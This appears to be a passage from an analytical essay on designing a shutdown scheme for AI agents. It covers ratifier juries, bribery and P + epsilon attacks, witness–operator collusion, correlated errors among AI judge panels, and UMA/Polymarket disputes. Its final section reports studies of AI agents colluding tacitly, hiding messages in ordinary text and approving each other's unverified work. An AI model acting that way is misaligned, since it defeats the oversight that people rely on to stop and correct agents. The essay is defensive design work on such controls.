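| Ratifier | Speed | Cost per case | Most competent at | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks proof | Seconds | Almost nothing | Conflicting signatures, numerical limits | Confirms harmless acts that fit the rule |
| Standing committee | Minutes to hours | Moderate, plus pay for being on call | Technical emergencies | Sides with the people who appointed it |
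| Randomly drawn jury | Days | Low to moderate | Everyday disputes with clear rules | Votes for the answer it expects others to give |
| Vote weighted by stake | Hours to days | Low per voter, but many voters | Large, obvious incidents | Protects the largest holders |
| Public authority or court | Days to years | High | Contracts, intentions and law | Decides too late |

A program is the best choice when the witness has two conflicting signatures. But if its rule is badly written, it will produce the same wrong verdict in every case that fits the rule.

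A committee can consider context, but enough of its members have to respond in time. Suppose each of six members independently has a 70 percent chance of answering within an hour. If any three can act together, as on Lido's committee, the committee can act within the hour 93 percent of the time. Requiring four lowers this to 74 percent.

Courts are slow, but they can give orders to people who never agreed to the scheme, which a private ratifier usually cannot do. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration company, acknowledges that international agreements do not recognize its rulings as arbitration. Its software can enforce a ruling only because both sides put their money under the software's control beforehand. A private ratifier for AI agents would likewise need advance agreements with operators and cloud hosts.

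### Kleros and its paid jurors

Kleros has run a court on Ethereum since 2018. The company reports more than a thousand rulings and over 760 active jurors in 23 specialized courts. To become a juror, a person buys tokens called PNK and stakes them in one of the courts. According to the Kleros tutorial, the minimum stake is 1,000 PNK for the beginners' court and 1,600 for a more demanding one. Jurors don't have to give their names or prove they know anything about the subject.

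The software draws jurors at random, in proportion to their stakes. In an example from *Kleros Long Paper v1.0.0* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020), six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them and the software draws five. Three people own one each and a fourth owns two, so the fourth person gets two votes. Splitting tokens across accounts doesn't improve anyone's chance of being drawn, because ten accounts with 100 tokens each together have the same chance as one account with 1,000.

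Lesaege and colleagues also describe an invented dispute in which an entrepreneur in France is unhappy with a website she ordered from a programmer in Guatemala. Three jurors have three days to read the evidence and vote. Each has locked up a fixed number of tokens per vote. Jurors whose votes match the final ruling share the fees and the tokens that the others lose.

Kleros relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked where two strangers should meet in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon, because it seemed the obvious choice. Kleros needs the truth to be similarly obvious to jurors. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) says the system gives jurors an incentive to think about what the other jurors will do. The other jurors' votes may not match the evidence. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*,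 by Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, studies the general problem, in which jurors don't care who wins and nobody can check the verdict. Payment is then the only incentive to judge well.

Kleros jurors must write a short justification, and they lose tokens if they miss the deadline. Kleros cannot check that they read the evidence. Its design assumes that careless jurors will vote with the minority more often, lose money and leave.

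Paying jurors for voting with the majority would work badly in a shutdown scheme where most triggers are false. Suppose seven jurors hear cases from the witness who is right 8.3 percent of the time, and a careful juror is wrong in a fifth of cases. The careful juror would vote with the majority about 81 percent of the time. A juror who always voted to reject, without reading the case, would match it about 91 percent of the time and earn more. If every juror did this, the jury would never confirm a violation.

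For this problem, Kleros' *Uncommon answers* suggests making the usual answer less profitable by setting separate fees and deposits for each possible vote. A shutdown scheme could pay more for a correct vote to confirm than for a correct vote to reject. It could also give jurors some invented cases with known answers, like the planted violations for witnesses.

Three days is too long for the example agent's jury, but each Kleros court can set its own time limit. A newer version of Kleros reached its hundredth case in a public test in September 2025 (Kleros, 2025). By May 2026, the developers had begun simplifying its code (Kleros, 2026).

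### Slashing vetoes at EigenLayer and Symbiotic

EigenLayer, built by Eigen Labs, lets people who have staked ether put the same money behind other services. A service can slash an operator's stake for breaking its rules. In the original plan, any service an operator joined could slash the operator's entire stake, so one faulty service could have harmed all the others. The plan therefore included a single committee that could veto any slash, and only approved services would be admitted.

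EigenLayer then dropped the committee. Each operator now sets aside a separate part of its stake for each service, and only that service can slash it. EigenLayer explains that this limits the damage from a bad slash, so it no longer needs a committee for the whole system or approval for new services. Slashing went live on 17 April 2025, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Launches Slashing on Mainnet April 17* (2025).

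A service on EigenLayer can slash an operator's stake for any reason, even without proof that a program could check. EigenCloud's *Design Slashing* encourages services to add their own delays and veto committees, which could be made up of technical experts. The committee has to finish its review before the operator can withdraw its stake, because afterward there may be no stake left to slash.

Symbiotic, a competing system, made vetoes optional. Whoever created a pool of stake chose permanently between no slashing, instant slashing and slashing with a veto. If they chose a veto, the service named a "resolver" that could cancel a slash. The resolver might be a committee or an outside court such as Kleros, and Symbiotic also allowed a quorum of several resolvers. The veto was meant to protect people while a new service's software was still unproven.

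Symbiotic's documentation gives an example with a five-day veto period and stake that remains slashable for seven days. The service requests a slash on the first day, the resolver can cancel it until the fifth, and the service can carry it out on the sixth or seventh. Because the veto takes five of the seven days, the service has only two days to notice the offense and make its request. A shutdown scheme would have to lock the operator's stake for much longer, since a witness may discover a violation weeks later.

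Neither system seems to have a well-documented case of a veto, partly because slashing has been rare. ether.fi's *PRIMEV*, a risk analysis of one service on Symbiotic, found no slashable event in nearly three months of live operation. These vetoes are useful as designs, but they provide little evidence of how well resolvers judge.

Symbiotic launched a second version on 1 July 2026 and now mainly provides shared collateral for products such as insurance and credit, according to The Block's *Symbiotic officially pivots to collateral markets with Core V2 launch* (2026). In this version, each application's own program orders slashes directly. Symbiotic's *Build an Application* leaves any challenge or dispute procedure to the application's developers. Both systems have moved the decision to the individual service. The people who run the service know its rules best, but they may also be the accusers.

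A veto period works for a penalty, because the stake stays locked in the meantime, but not for a pause, because the example agent's violation would be over in 20 hours, long before a five-day veto period ended. The agent should stop at once, and the operator should not lose its stake until somebody has had time to object.

### The Sui freeze

Sui is a proof-of-stake blockchain. On 22 May 2025, a thief exploited a software flaw in Cetus, an exchange on Sui, and took about $220 million. The thief moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators then began refusing transactions from the thief's accounts, which trapped the remaining $162 million or so.

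A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can block one. They could refuse the thief's transactions without changing anyone's balance. Taking the money back was harder because it required a software change to move the money without the thief's keys.

The validators voted on that change, with each vote weighted by stake. The vote ended on 29 May, a week after the theft, with about 91 percent of the stake in favor. The money went to an account jointly controlled by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and OtterSec, a security company.

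Sui's validators separated a quick, reversible freeze from the slower decision to take the money, which would have been hard to reverse. This is a good model for AI agents, but the case was easy because few people doubted that a theft had happened and the validators shared an interest in protecting Sui's reputation. Confirming a stop on an AI agent may require harder judgments, such as whether a sales message was deceptive. Critics also objected that validators could use the same power to freeze an innocent person's account.

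A stake vote would be a poor way to judge ordinary triggers. Most holders would have no reason to study a dispute about heaters, and the largest holders might be operators themselves.

### When the ratifier does not answer

If a ratifier misses its deadline, the rules must determine whether the stop lapses or stands. Lido's emergency pauses lapse unless voters extend them. In Symbiotic's first version, a slash went ahead unless the resolver vetoed it. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary's silence would count as a refusal to reconsider, so the order would stand. Letting a stop lapse risks missing a violation, while letting it stand prolongs false stops.

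Suppose the deadline passes without a verdict, and the scheme could keep the example agent paused for one more day. If the agent is innocent, its operator loses another $48,000. If it is guilty and the witness acted in time, the extra day can prevent $1 million of harm, but only if the ratifiers rule before it ends. Otherwise the violation just starts a day later. If s is the chance that they rule in time, and they rule correctly, the extra day is worthwhile when

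p × s × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 48,000

For a trigger with an 8.3 percent chance of being right, s has to be above 53 percent. If the owner of the disputed account has also denied giving permission, the chance rises to 47 percent and s only has to be above 5 percent. A stop based on weak evidence should therefore lapse unless a verdict is expected soon, while one based on strong evidence should stand for a limited time.

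The same default need not apply to money. A penalty should require an actual decision, because if the operator lost a large sum from its stake whenever the ratifier failed to respond, an overworked ratifier could do serious harm through inaction.

Returning the bond when ratifiers don't answer seems fair to the witness, because nobody has found the accusation false, but it also makes griefing cheaper. If ratifiers failed to answer a fifth of the time, the bond needed to deter the competitor would rise from $17,750 to about $22,200. Fining late ratifiers, as Kleros does, would reduce the problem for both sides.

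### How much a larger panel helps

People often make better decisions by majority vote than alone, as long as they make different mistakes. If each member of a panel is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, a panel of seven reaches the wrong verdict only when at least four of them are wrong in the same case. The chance of that is 3.3 percent. This table gives the chance of a wrong verdict for panels of different sizes:

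| Members | Each wrong 20% of the time | Each wrong one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 25.9% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 17.3% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 5.6% |

These differences matter because the required bond rises with the wrongful-confirmation rate, from about $17,750 at 2 percent to about $36,800 at 3.3 percent, with a matching reward of $766,000. No bond is enough above 4.6 percent, and a rate of 17.3 percent is far above that limit. Even a panel of 21 exceeds the limit if each member is wrong one time in three. A panel of seven exceeds it once each member is wrong about 22 percent of the time.

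Setting the reward separately from the bond works somewhat better. If the panel is wrong in 17.3 percent of cases, a bond of about $68,000 and a reward of about $266,000 would deter the competitor and still encourage honest witnesses. But few witnesses could risk $68,000 on a panel with that error rate.

Even a fairly accurate panel will be wrong in many of its confirmations when most triggers are false. The panel with the 3.3 percent error rate would confirm about 8.7 of the nine true triggers and 3.3 of the 100 false ones, so 28 percent of its confirmations would be wrong. The resulting 72 percent chance of a violation is enough to keep an agent paused, but permanent termination requires at least 75 percent. If the scheme required five votes out of seven for termination, about 94 percent of confirmations would be right, but the panel would fail to confirm 15 percent of real violations.

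Absent members can undo these gains. If two of the seven don't vote and a majority of the remaining five decides, the chance of a wrong verdict rises to 5.8 percent, above the limit. If confirmation still requires four votes, the panel confirms only 0.7 percent of false triggers but rejects 26 percent of true ones. Replacing absent members quickly would be better than either rule.

Nobody has measured how often people would misjudge accusations against AI agents, so the 20 percent figure is an assumption. The assumption that jurors err independently is weaker, because seven jurors who see the same forged contract may all believe it.

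### Why AI judges make the same mistakes

AI models can read a file in seconds, and a panel of them costs little, but they tend to be wrong about the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

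On the main set of 1,000 pairs, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number with independent mistakes is less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

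Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes. If r is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide, a panel of n judges has

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli measured r, the correlation between the models' errors, at 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same r cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Smarter ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

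Two other studies found similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labeling for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and instructions were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that models agreed on wrong answers 60 percent of the time on some benchmarks.

The two 2026 papers have conflicting results on whether mixing developers helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, and the panel beat every individual judge. In Kohli's test, the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. A scheme should therefore measure how often its judges fail together instead of counting how many developers they come from.

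To see how this affects a shutdown scheme, suppose 9 percent of cases contain something that misleads every AI judge, such as a convincing forgery, and on the rest each judge is independently wrong about 12 percent of the time. Each judge is still wrong in 20 percent of all cases, and the correlation is close to Kohli's. A panel of seven would be wrong 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent if all errors were independent. A panel of 21 would be wrong 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.10 percent. Both panels exceed the 4.6 percent limit, and adding more judges would never bring the error rate below 9 percent.

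Newer models may do better, since Kohli's were mostly from 2025. The sentence pairs were also unusually ambiguous. On a different test, where the panel chose the better of two answers, it was right 93 percent of the time but still had only two effective votes. Kohli estimated that human panels had four to six, although scoring people against the majority view of other people probably makes them look better than they are.

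### Models that lean toward one side

Rulings can also depend on which AI model decides the case. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, uses Kleros jurors to settle some customer complaints. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written by three people from Kleros and published by Wolters Kluwer, describes an experiment that gave 99 of these cases to AI models with the same rules as the jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' record.

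The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, ruled differently from its predecessor in 11 cases. In ten of them the ruling changed from the customer to the company, because the newer model required more proof from customers. In one case a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been unused since 2022, and Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorized it. The older model ruled for the customer, but the newer one ruled that Lemon's weak defense did not prove the customer's claim.

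The experiment shows that a software update can change the standard of proof without anyone deciding to change it, but not which model was right. A shutdown scheme should tell its judges how probable a violation must be for them to confirm a stop, test each new version of the model on old cases, and keep the old version until the results are acceptable. Operators should not choose the model, since they would pick one that favors them.

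The three authors recommend panels of several models, possibly dozens, to average out such leanings. This could help where models lean in opposite directions, but it would do little about the mistakes they share, which Kohli's results suggest are the larger problem.

### Fast AI decisions and slow human ones

Some proposals already give AI a large role in enforcement. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) describes an AI supervisor for markets in tokens that represent property or art. The supervisor can recommend or directly carry out actions such as freezing tokens and slashing stakes. If the same system detects an offense, judges it and imposes the penalty, nobody is left to catch its mistakes.

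In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead combine programs, AI models and human experts to audit the reasoning of AI systems, and weight their votes by stake. They prove that the verdict will be correct even if 30 percent of the auditors are malicious. But they start by assuming that votes are independent, and treat correlated errors as a separate complication. In tests the system was 72.4 percent accurate. If it were equally accurate at judging triggers, its error rate would be six times the 4.6 percent limit.

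A less accurate judge can still be useful for a decision that is easy to reverse. Suppose a single AI model, wrong 20 percent of the time, reads each trigger within minutes and decides only whether the agent stays paused during the full review. It would release about 80 of the 100 innocent agents, which would save their operators $3.8 million. It would also release about 1.8 of the nine guilty ones, which would cost outsiders $1.8 million. Only about 2 percent of the released agents would be guilty, which is below the 4.6 percent threshold for a day's stop. About 26 percent of the agents kept paused would be guilty, which is above it.

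Human ratifiers would then decide every case, including those of the released agents, and only they could take an operator's stake or terminate an agent. AULA, by Blycha and colleagues, can similarly send an action to a named person for approval. Kohli mentions a 2025 system by Jung and colleagues that passes a case to people when the AI judge's confidence is low. That would save work, but a model completely fooled by a forgery can still be highly confident. Large penalties should therefore require human approval however confident the model is.

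The human ratifiers should also vote before they see the model's opinion. If they read it first, they may repeat its mistakes, and the eight opinions would then provide little more information than one.

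## How witnesses, operators and ratifiers collude

Ratifiers can rule wrongly on purpose as well as by mistake, and the witness and the operator in a dispute can secretly be working together. More evidence does little to prevent this, because the colluders already know the truth. The scheme has to guard against collusion through the way it handles money, votes and information.

### Operators that report themselves

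Suppose the example agent's operator has deposited a $1 million stake and loses all of it if the ratifiers confirm a violation. The witness receives $370,000 of it. An operator that expects to be caught can ask a friend to file the trigger first. The friend wins the case and gives the operator the reward, so the operator loses $630,000 instead of $1 million. If the violation earned the operator $700,000, it still makes a $70,000 profit.

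The larger the witness's reward, the more of its stake a colluding operator can recover. If the scheme paid the whole stake to the witness, the operator would get all its money back. Ethereum has this problem on a small scale, because the reward for reporting a validator equals the initial penalty. A scheme should therefore withhold a large part of the stake from the witness. It could use that part to compensate victims, provided it checks that they are real, since the operator's friends could pose as victims too.

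An operator's friend who reports a violation in the first hour helps outsiders by stopping it early. It is a bigger problem if the operator lets the violation run for 19 hours and then has a friend report it. The scheme can discourage this by scaling the reward to the harm that a stop can still prevent. With one hour left, a stop can prevent only $50,000 of harm, so the reward would be $18,500 and the operator would lose $981,500. Honest witnesses would still have the right incentive, because with a $17,750 bond, the smaller reward makes filing worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 49 percent, which is also the threshold for a 24-hour stop at that point.

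A witness friendly to the operator can also lose a case on purpose to weaken later accusations. This costs the pair the $17,750 bond and up to $48,000 in lost business, for a total of up to $65,750. If the next witness had to wait a day for a ratifier before the agent stopped, the operator could finish the entire 20-hour violation. A witness with strong new evidence should therefore still get an immediate pause. The ratifiers should request the operator's records themselves, so that a friendly witness cannot choose what they see.

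### Buying a witness's silence

An operator can also pay a real witness to say nothing. Suppose a supplier has conclusive proof of the violation, and filing a trigger would earn the supplier $370,000 and cost the operator $1 million. Any payment between those two sums leaves both better off than if the supplier filed. They might settle on $600,000, and outsiders would lose $1 million.

A larger reward leaves less room for such a deal but makes self-reporting cheaper. The $630,000 difference between the stake and the reward is both the most the two sides can gain from a deal and the penalty that remains after a friend's report, so no choice of reward can solve both problems.

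Silence is harder to buy when several witnesses saw the violation. The operator has to offer each of them more than $370,000, so it could afford to silence two for about $740,000, but three would cost at least $1.11 million, which is more than its stake. A witness who takes the money could also pass the evidence to someone else, who then files.

### Threats and provoked violations

A witness with no evidence can still demand money by threatening to file a false trigger. If the ratifiers confirm 2 percent of false triggers, carrying out the threat costs the witness $10,000 on average and the operator $48,000. A single threat is not very believable, because once the operator refuses to pay, the witness only loses money by filing. A witness who threatens many operators has more reason to carry out one threat, since it frightens the others.

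The best protection against a witness who demands payment not to trigger a shutdown is to make false triggers less harmful. If a weak trigger only blocks orders on one account, and the disruption costs the operator $100 an hour, a full day costs $2,400, and the operator would have no reason to pay the witness more than that. Operators should also be able to register a demand for payment, after which any trigger from the same person would earn no reward and would need a ratifier's approval before taking effect. A guilty operator might invent a demand to restrict a witness, so it should have to produce the message, and other witnesses should keep all their rights.

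The reward also gives people a reason to cause the violations they report. A witness who does this should get no reward, but the agent should stay paused if other people could set it off in the same way. For example, a purchasing agent that strangers can talk into placing unauthorized orders is dangerous no matter who did it first. Security researchers, who provoke agents for good reasons, could register their tests in advance, use invented accounts and receive a fixed fee.

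### A bribe that nobody has to pay

The most direct way to corrupt a verdict is to bribe the ratifiers. In their study of bribery on proof-of-stake blockchains, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) distinguish bribes paid for following the attacker's instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. The first kind is expensive because the attacker pays even if the attack fails. The second is cheaper but less tempting, because a ratifier who expects the others to vote honestly expects to receive nothing.

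Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a more troubling arrangement, devised by Andrew Miller, in which the attacker pays only if the attack fails. Suppose each juror earns $100 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The trigger is false, so an honest jury would reject it. The attacker promises $101 to every juror who votes to confirm, but only if the majority rejects. A juror's earnings then look like this:

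| | You vote to reject | You vote to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Most others reject | $100 | $101, from the attacker |
| Most others confirm | $0 | $100 |

Voting to confirm pays more in both rows, so a juror gains by confirming even if they expect the attack to fail, because the attacker has promised to pay them in that case. If every juror reasons this way, they all confirm the false trigger, and the attacker owes nothing because the majority did not reject it. The P + epsilon attack is named after the promised amount, which is the normal payment, P, plus a tiny extra amount, epsilon.

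The attacker risks at most $303 for a chance at a $370,000 reward, because if a jury of seven rejects the trigger, at most three jurors voted to confirm it. Juror deposits increase the attacker's risk. If jurors in the minority also lose $1,000 each, the attacker has to promise each juror more than $1,100, and a failed attack could cost about $3,300. Buterin describes a stronger version by Paul Sztorc, in which minority voters lose more when the vote is close, up to their whole deposit. The attacker then has to prove that it could pay much larger sums, though it still pays nothing if it succeeds.

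The jurors also have to believe that the attacker will pay the bribe. The attacker can lock the money in a blockchain program that releases it automatically. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) explain that such a program can often check a signature or mathematical proof that someone did what the attacker asked, and pay at the same moment. The attacker and the juror then don't have to trust each other.

All this assumes that jurors care only about money. Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough people behave altruistically. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even a simple voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery. For example, the operator could promise $101 to jurors who vote to reject if most others confirm. A juror would then earn the most by voting against the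 majority, whichever way it went, so nobody could predict the verdict. An unpredictable verdict is better for an innocent operator than certain defeat, but innocent operators should not have to depend on one.

### Secret votes, larger juries and split chains

One defense against bribery is to hide the votes. UMA, a blockchain service that settles factual disputes by a vote of its token holders, does this in two 24-hour stages. Voters first submit a fingerprint of their vote combined with a random number, which conceals their choice. They then reveal the vote and the number, and the software checks both against the fingerprint. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) argues that bribery fails because nobody can verify a vote until afterward. However, in the attack that Buterin describes, the briber already pays after the count, when every vote is public.

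Voters can also reveal their choice early. The Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015) describes how a voter can show conspirators the vote and the random number, and lock up money as a guarantee against changing the vote. The post proposes letting anyone bet on how a voter will vote and forcing the voter to take the other side. Voters who revealed their plans could then lose money to their own conspirators, who could bet anonymously. The post notes that this allows a new kind of blackmail, "do what I want or I'll force you to gamble with me", and suggests limiting the size of the bets.

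UMA's method stops lazy voters from copying one another, but to stop bribery, a scheme would need to prevent jurors from proving how they voted, as a secret ballot does in an election. It would also have to discourage informal deals. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reported that UMA's voters sometimes argue over the answer in an online chatroom, so they may know how others are voting even while the blockchain keeps the votes secret.

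Another defense is to let the losing side appeal to a larger panel. Kleros doubles the panel and adds one juror at each appeal, so three jurors become seven and then 15. According to *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar court for the Solana blockchain, this makes the cost of bribery grow exponentially. But a larger panel may still be cheap to bribe. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) studied blockchain miners and found that a majority of many small participants can be cheap to bribe, because each one barely affects the outcome and most of the damage falls on others.

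The same reasoning applies to jurors. Suppose each juror owns tokens that would lose $5,000 in value if a corrupt verdict discredited the court. A juror with a one-in-three chance of casting the deciding vote has an expected loss of about $1,670 from taking a bribe, while a juror with a 1 percent chance has an expected loss of only $50. Bribing two of three jurors would then cost over $3,300, and bribing 51 of 101 would cost about $2,550. Larger juries therefore need individual deposits, because a juror who loses a deposit bears the whole loss.

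Buterin also considered letting each round of voters decide which voters from the previous round get paid, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every future round. But if voters expect the attacker to corrupt even one later round, they have a reason to vote with the attacker from the start.

The most drastic response to collusion is to split the system. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, suggests letting anyone challenge a vote by putting down a very large deposit, 50 times a voter's normal payment in the example. The system then divides into two copies, one for each answer, each with its own tokens. Challengers lose their deposit in the copy that keeps the original answer and profit in the other. Users choose which copy to trust, so dishonest voters should end up with most of the tokens in a system nobody uses.

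An AI agent can't be divided like this because it is either running or stopped, and two rival courts would send conflicting orders to the same cloud host. Operators and hosts could still agree in advance on how to move to a new court if somebody captured the old one.

### Exchanges that voted with their customers' tokens

Token holders elected the validators of Steem, a social media blockchain. In 2020, according to UMA, Justin Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain, worked with exchanges including Binance and Huobi, which used their customers' tokens to vote out Steem's validators. Users who opposed the takeover copied the blockchain and launched the copy as Hive.

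The votes and the split are public record. "Hostile takeover" is UMA's term, and the votes alone do not show what each exchange knew about the plan. UMA cites the case as an argument for secret voting, because Sun's side could see the votes and time its move. But even in a secret vote, an exchange or other company that holds customers' tokens can vote with them without risking its own money.

A shutdown court that let large companies manage jurors' stakes would have the same weakness. A court could instead let only token owners serve as jurors. It could also count newly staked tokens only after several weeks, which would give honest jurors time to notice a sudden accumulation.

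### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025 UMA's voters faced accusations of manipulation. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, relies on UMA to settle disputes about what happened. At the time, anyone could propose an answer by posting a $750 bond, and the answer became final if nobody challenged it. According to The Defiant, people can challenge a proposed answer twice before it goes to a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute about 1.5 percent of proposals, that a vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

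The disputed bet was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the market's estimated probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had reached no official agreement. UMA's process settled the $7 million market as "yes".

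CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) used blockchain records to trace about 1.3 million UMA tokens to BornTooLate.eth, a wallet that was among the five largest voters and voted "yes". *Accord* puts one actor's share of the voting power at about 25 percent and holds that this actor changed the outcome. The two figures may measure different things, because one person can control several wallets. Since a quarter of the votes is not a majority, other people must have voted "yes" too.

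The motive is less clear. CoinDesk called the vote an attack, while UMA's supporters insisted the system had worked as intended. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure".

The amounts won and lost do not suggest an obvious bribe. CoinDesk found that the largest winner made about $55,000 and the largest loser lost about $73,000. The wallet's owner had started buying tokens more than a year earlier, and the holdings would have cost over $2 million. An attacker could have resold the tokens, but if the scandal lowered their price by even 3 percent, the owner would have lost $60,000, more than the largest winner gained. The voter may have had another motive, shared in several people's winnings, or read the question differently.

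Other voters may have followed out of fear. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, uses this market as an example of how people might hesitate to vote for the truth when a large holder supports the wrong answer. According to Oxford Law Blogs, both UMA and Kleros reward people for matching the majority. Voters who expected to be in the minority would therefore have stood to lose money by voting honestly.

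### Voters with money on the answer

A few wallets hold much of UMA's voting power. *SoK* found that the top five controlled 45.6 percent of the votes in 2025 and the top 13 more than 65 percent, enough to decide a dispute. In 2026 CryptoRank reported on an analysis of more than 6,400 voting addresses, which found that nine wallets held half the voting power and had won nearly every dispute they voted in. Their record does not prove that they were wrong or worked together, because large holders' own votes help form the majority that counts as winning.

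Drawing jurors at random, as Kleros does, would not fully prevent collusion. Someone who owned a quarter of all stake would get at least four of seven votes about 7 percent of the time. With a $17,750 bond and a $370,000 reward, that person could file false triggers and make an average of about $9,600 on each, even if every other juror was honest and always right. A shutdown scheme should therefore limit how much of the total stake any one owner can hold.

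A UMA voter can bet directly on the answer being voted on, whereas MakerDAO's hypothetical attacker would have had to bet on a fall in the token's price. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 disputes over four months and found that 36 involved voters with active bets on the market they were deciding, and that these voters always voted in line with their bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation, as The Defiant summarizes it, linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts but found a voter with a financial stake in about one in five disputes. The results probably differ because the two investigations used different samples and different methods of matching wallets to people.

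Matching votes and bets are evidence of a conflict of interest but don't prove dishonesty, because a person who sincerely believes the answer is "yes" will bet on it and vote for it. Polymarket told Barron's that losing tokens is a strong deterrent to false votes. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicts were too small to matter. In 2025 he also told DL News, for its coverage of a different dispute, that he had seen no evidence of collusion.

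Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that a voter known as Scout acknowledged regularly voting on markets while holding bets in them. Scout argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". A group called UMA.rocks removed Scout, a prominent member, over allegations of market manipulation, which remain unproven. A lawsuit covered by Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, makes the similarly unproven claim that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

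*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) provides some evidence that most rulings are reasonable. Wen, Zhou and Huang asked five AI models to search the web and settle 259 disputes, using only information from before UMA's decision. The three best models agreed with UMA in 88 to 90 percent of cases. This suggests that UMA's voters usually follow the public evidence, but it doesn't show who was right in the remaining cases. The models might also have found commentary that predicted the vote.

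Corruption is hardest to detect when a question has no clear answer. Wen and colleagues describe a market with over $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and bettors disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA's voters chose "no", and Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. Because an honest voter could have defended either answer, a vote alone would not have revealed a bribe. Corrupt jurors would be just as hard to identify in disputes over whether a sales agent's message was deceptive.

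UMA and Polymarket have since changed the early stages of the process. In May 2025 UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside the voting app, which might have helped in the minerals case. In August its voters approved *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which proposed a new version of the software. This version accepts answers only from approved proposers, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Anyone may still dispute an answer, and disputes still go to the token holders. By November there were 177 approved addresses, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that wrong proposals had fallen by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month.

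Those are large improvements, but they mainly prevent careless proposals. They do not change who votes or stop voters from betting. A shutdown scheme that copied this reform would restrict who could be a witness but leave the ratifiers unchanged, so it would exclude outsiders without making verdicts harder to buy. The scheme should first bar ratifiers from betting on a case or trading with either side.

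### Collusion among AI agents

If AI agents act as witnesses or ratifiers, they may collude without a bribe. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and studies in which language models hid messages in ordinary text. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that pairs of AI agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work often kept doing so after the reward ended. Removing a bad incentive may therefore not fix the behavior of AI ratifiers, and it would be safer to start each case with copies that have no memory of earlier cases or of one another.

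Investigators could not rely on suspicious votes alone, because AI jurors may reach the same wrong verdict through a shared weakness rather than collusion. Kohli's models often made the same mistakes without any contact. Messages, payments or a common owner would be better evidence of collusion.

Recording who owns each agent makes a common owner easier to find. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that traces every agent to a responsible human, who bears its penalties and receives its rewards. Humans judge disputes, and AI clerks brief them on the evidence but cannot vote or hold stakes. A shutdown scheme could likewise ensure that whoever summarizes the evidence for the jurors gains nothing from the verdict. However, *AgentCity* assumes that most owners are reasonable, and even if they are, a corrupt coalition needs only a majority of one jury to decide a case.

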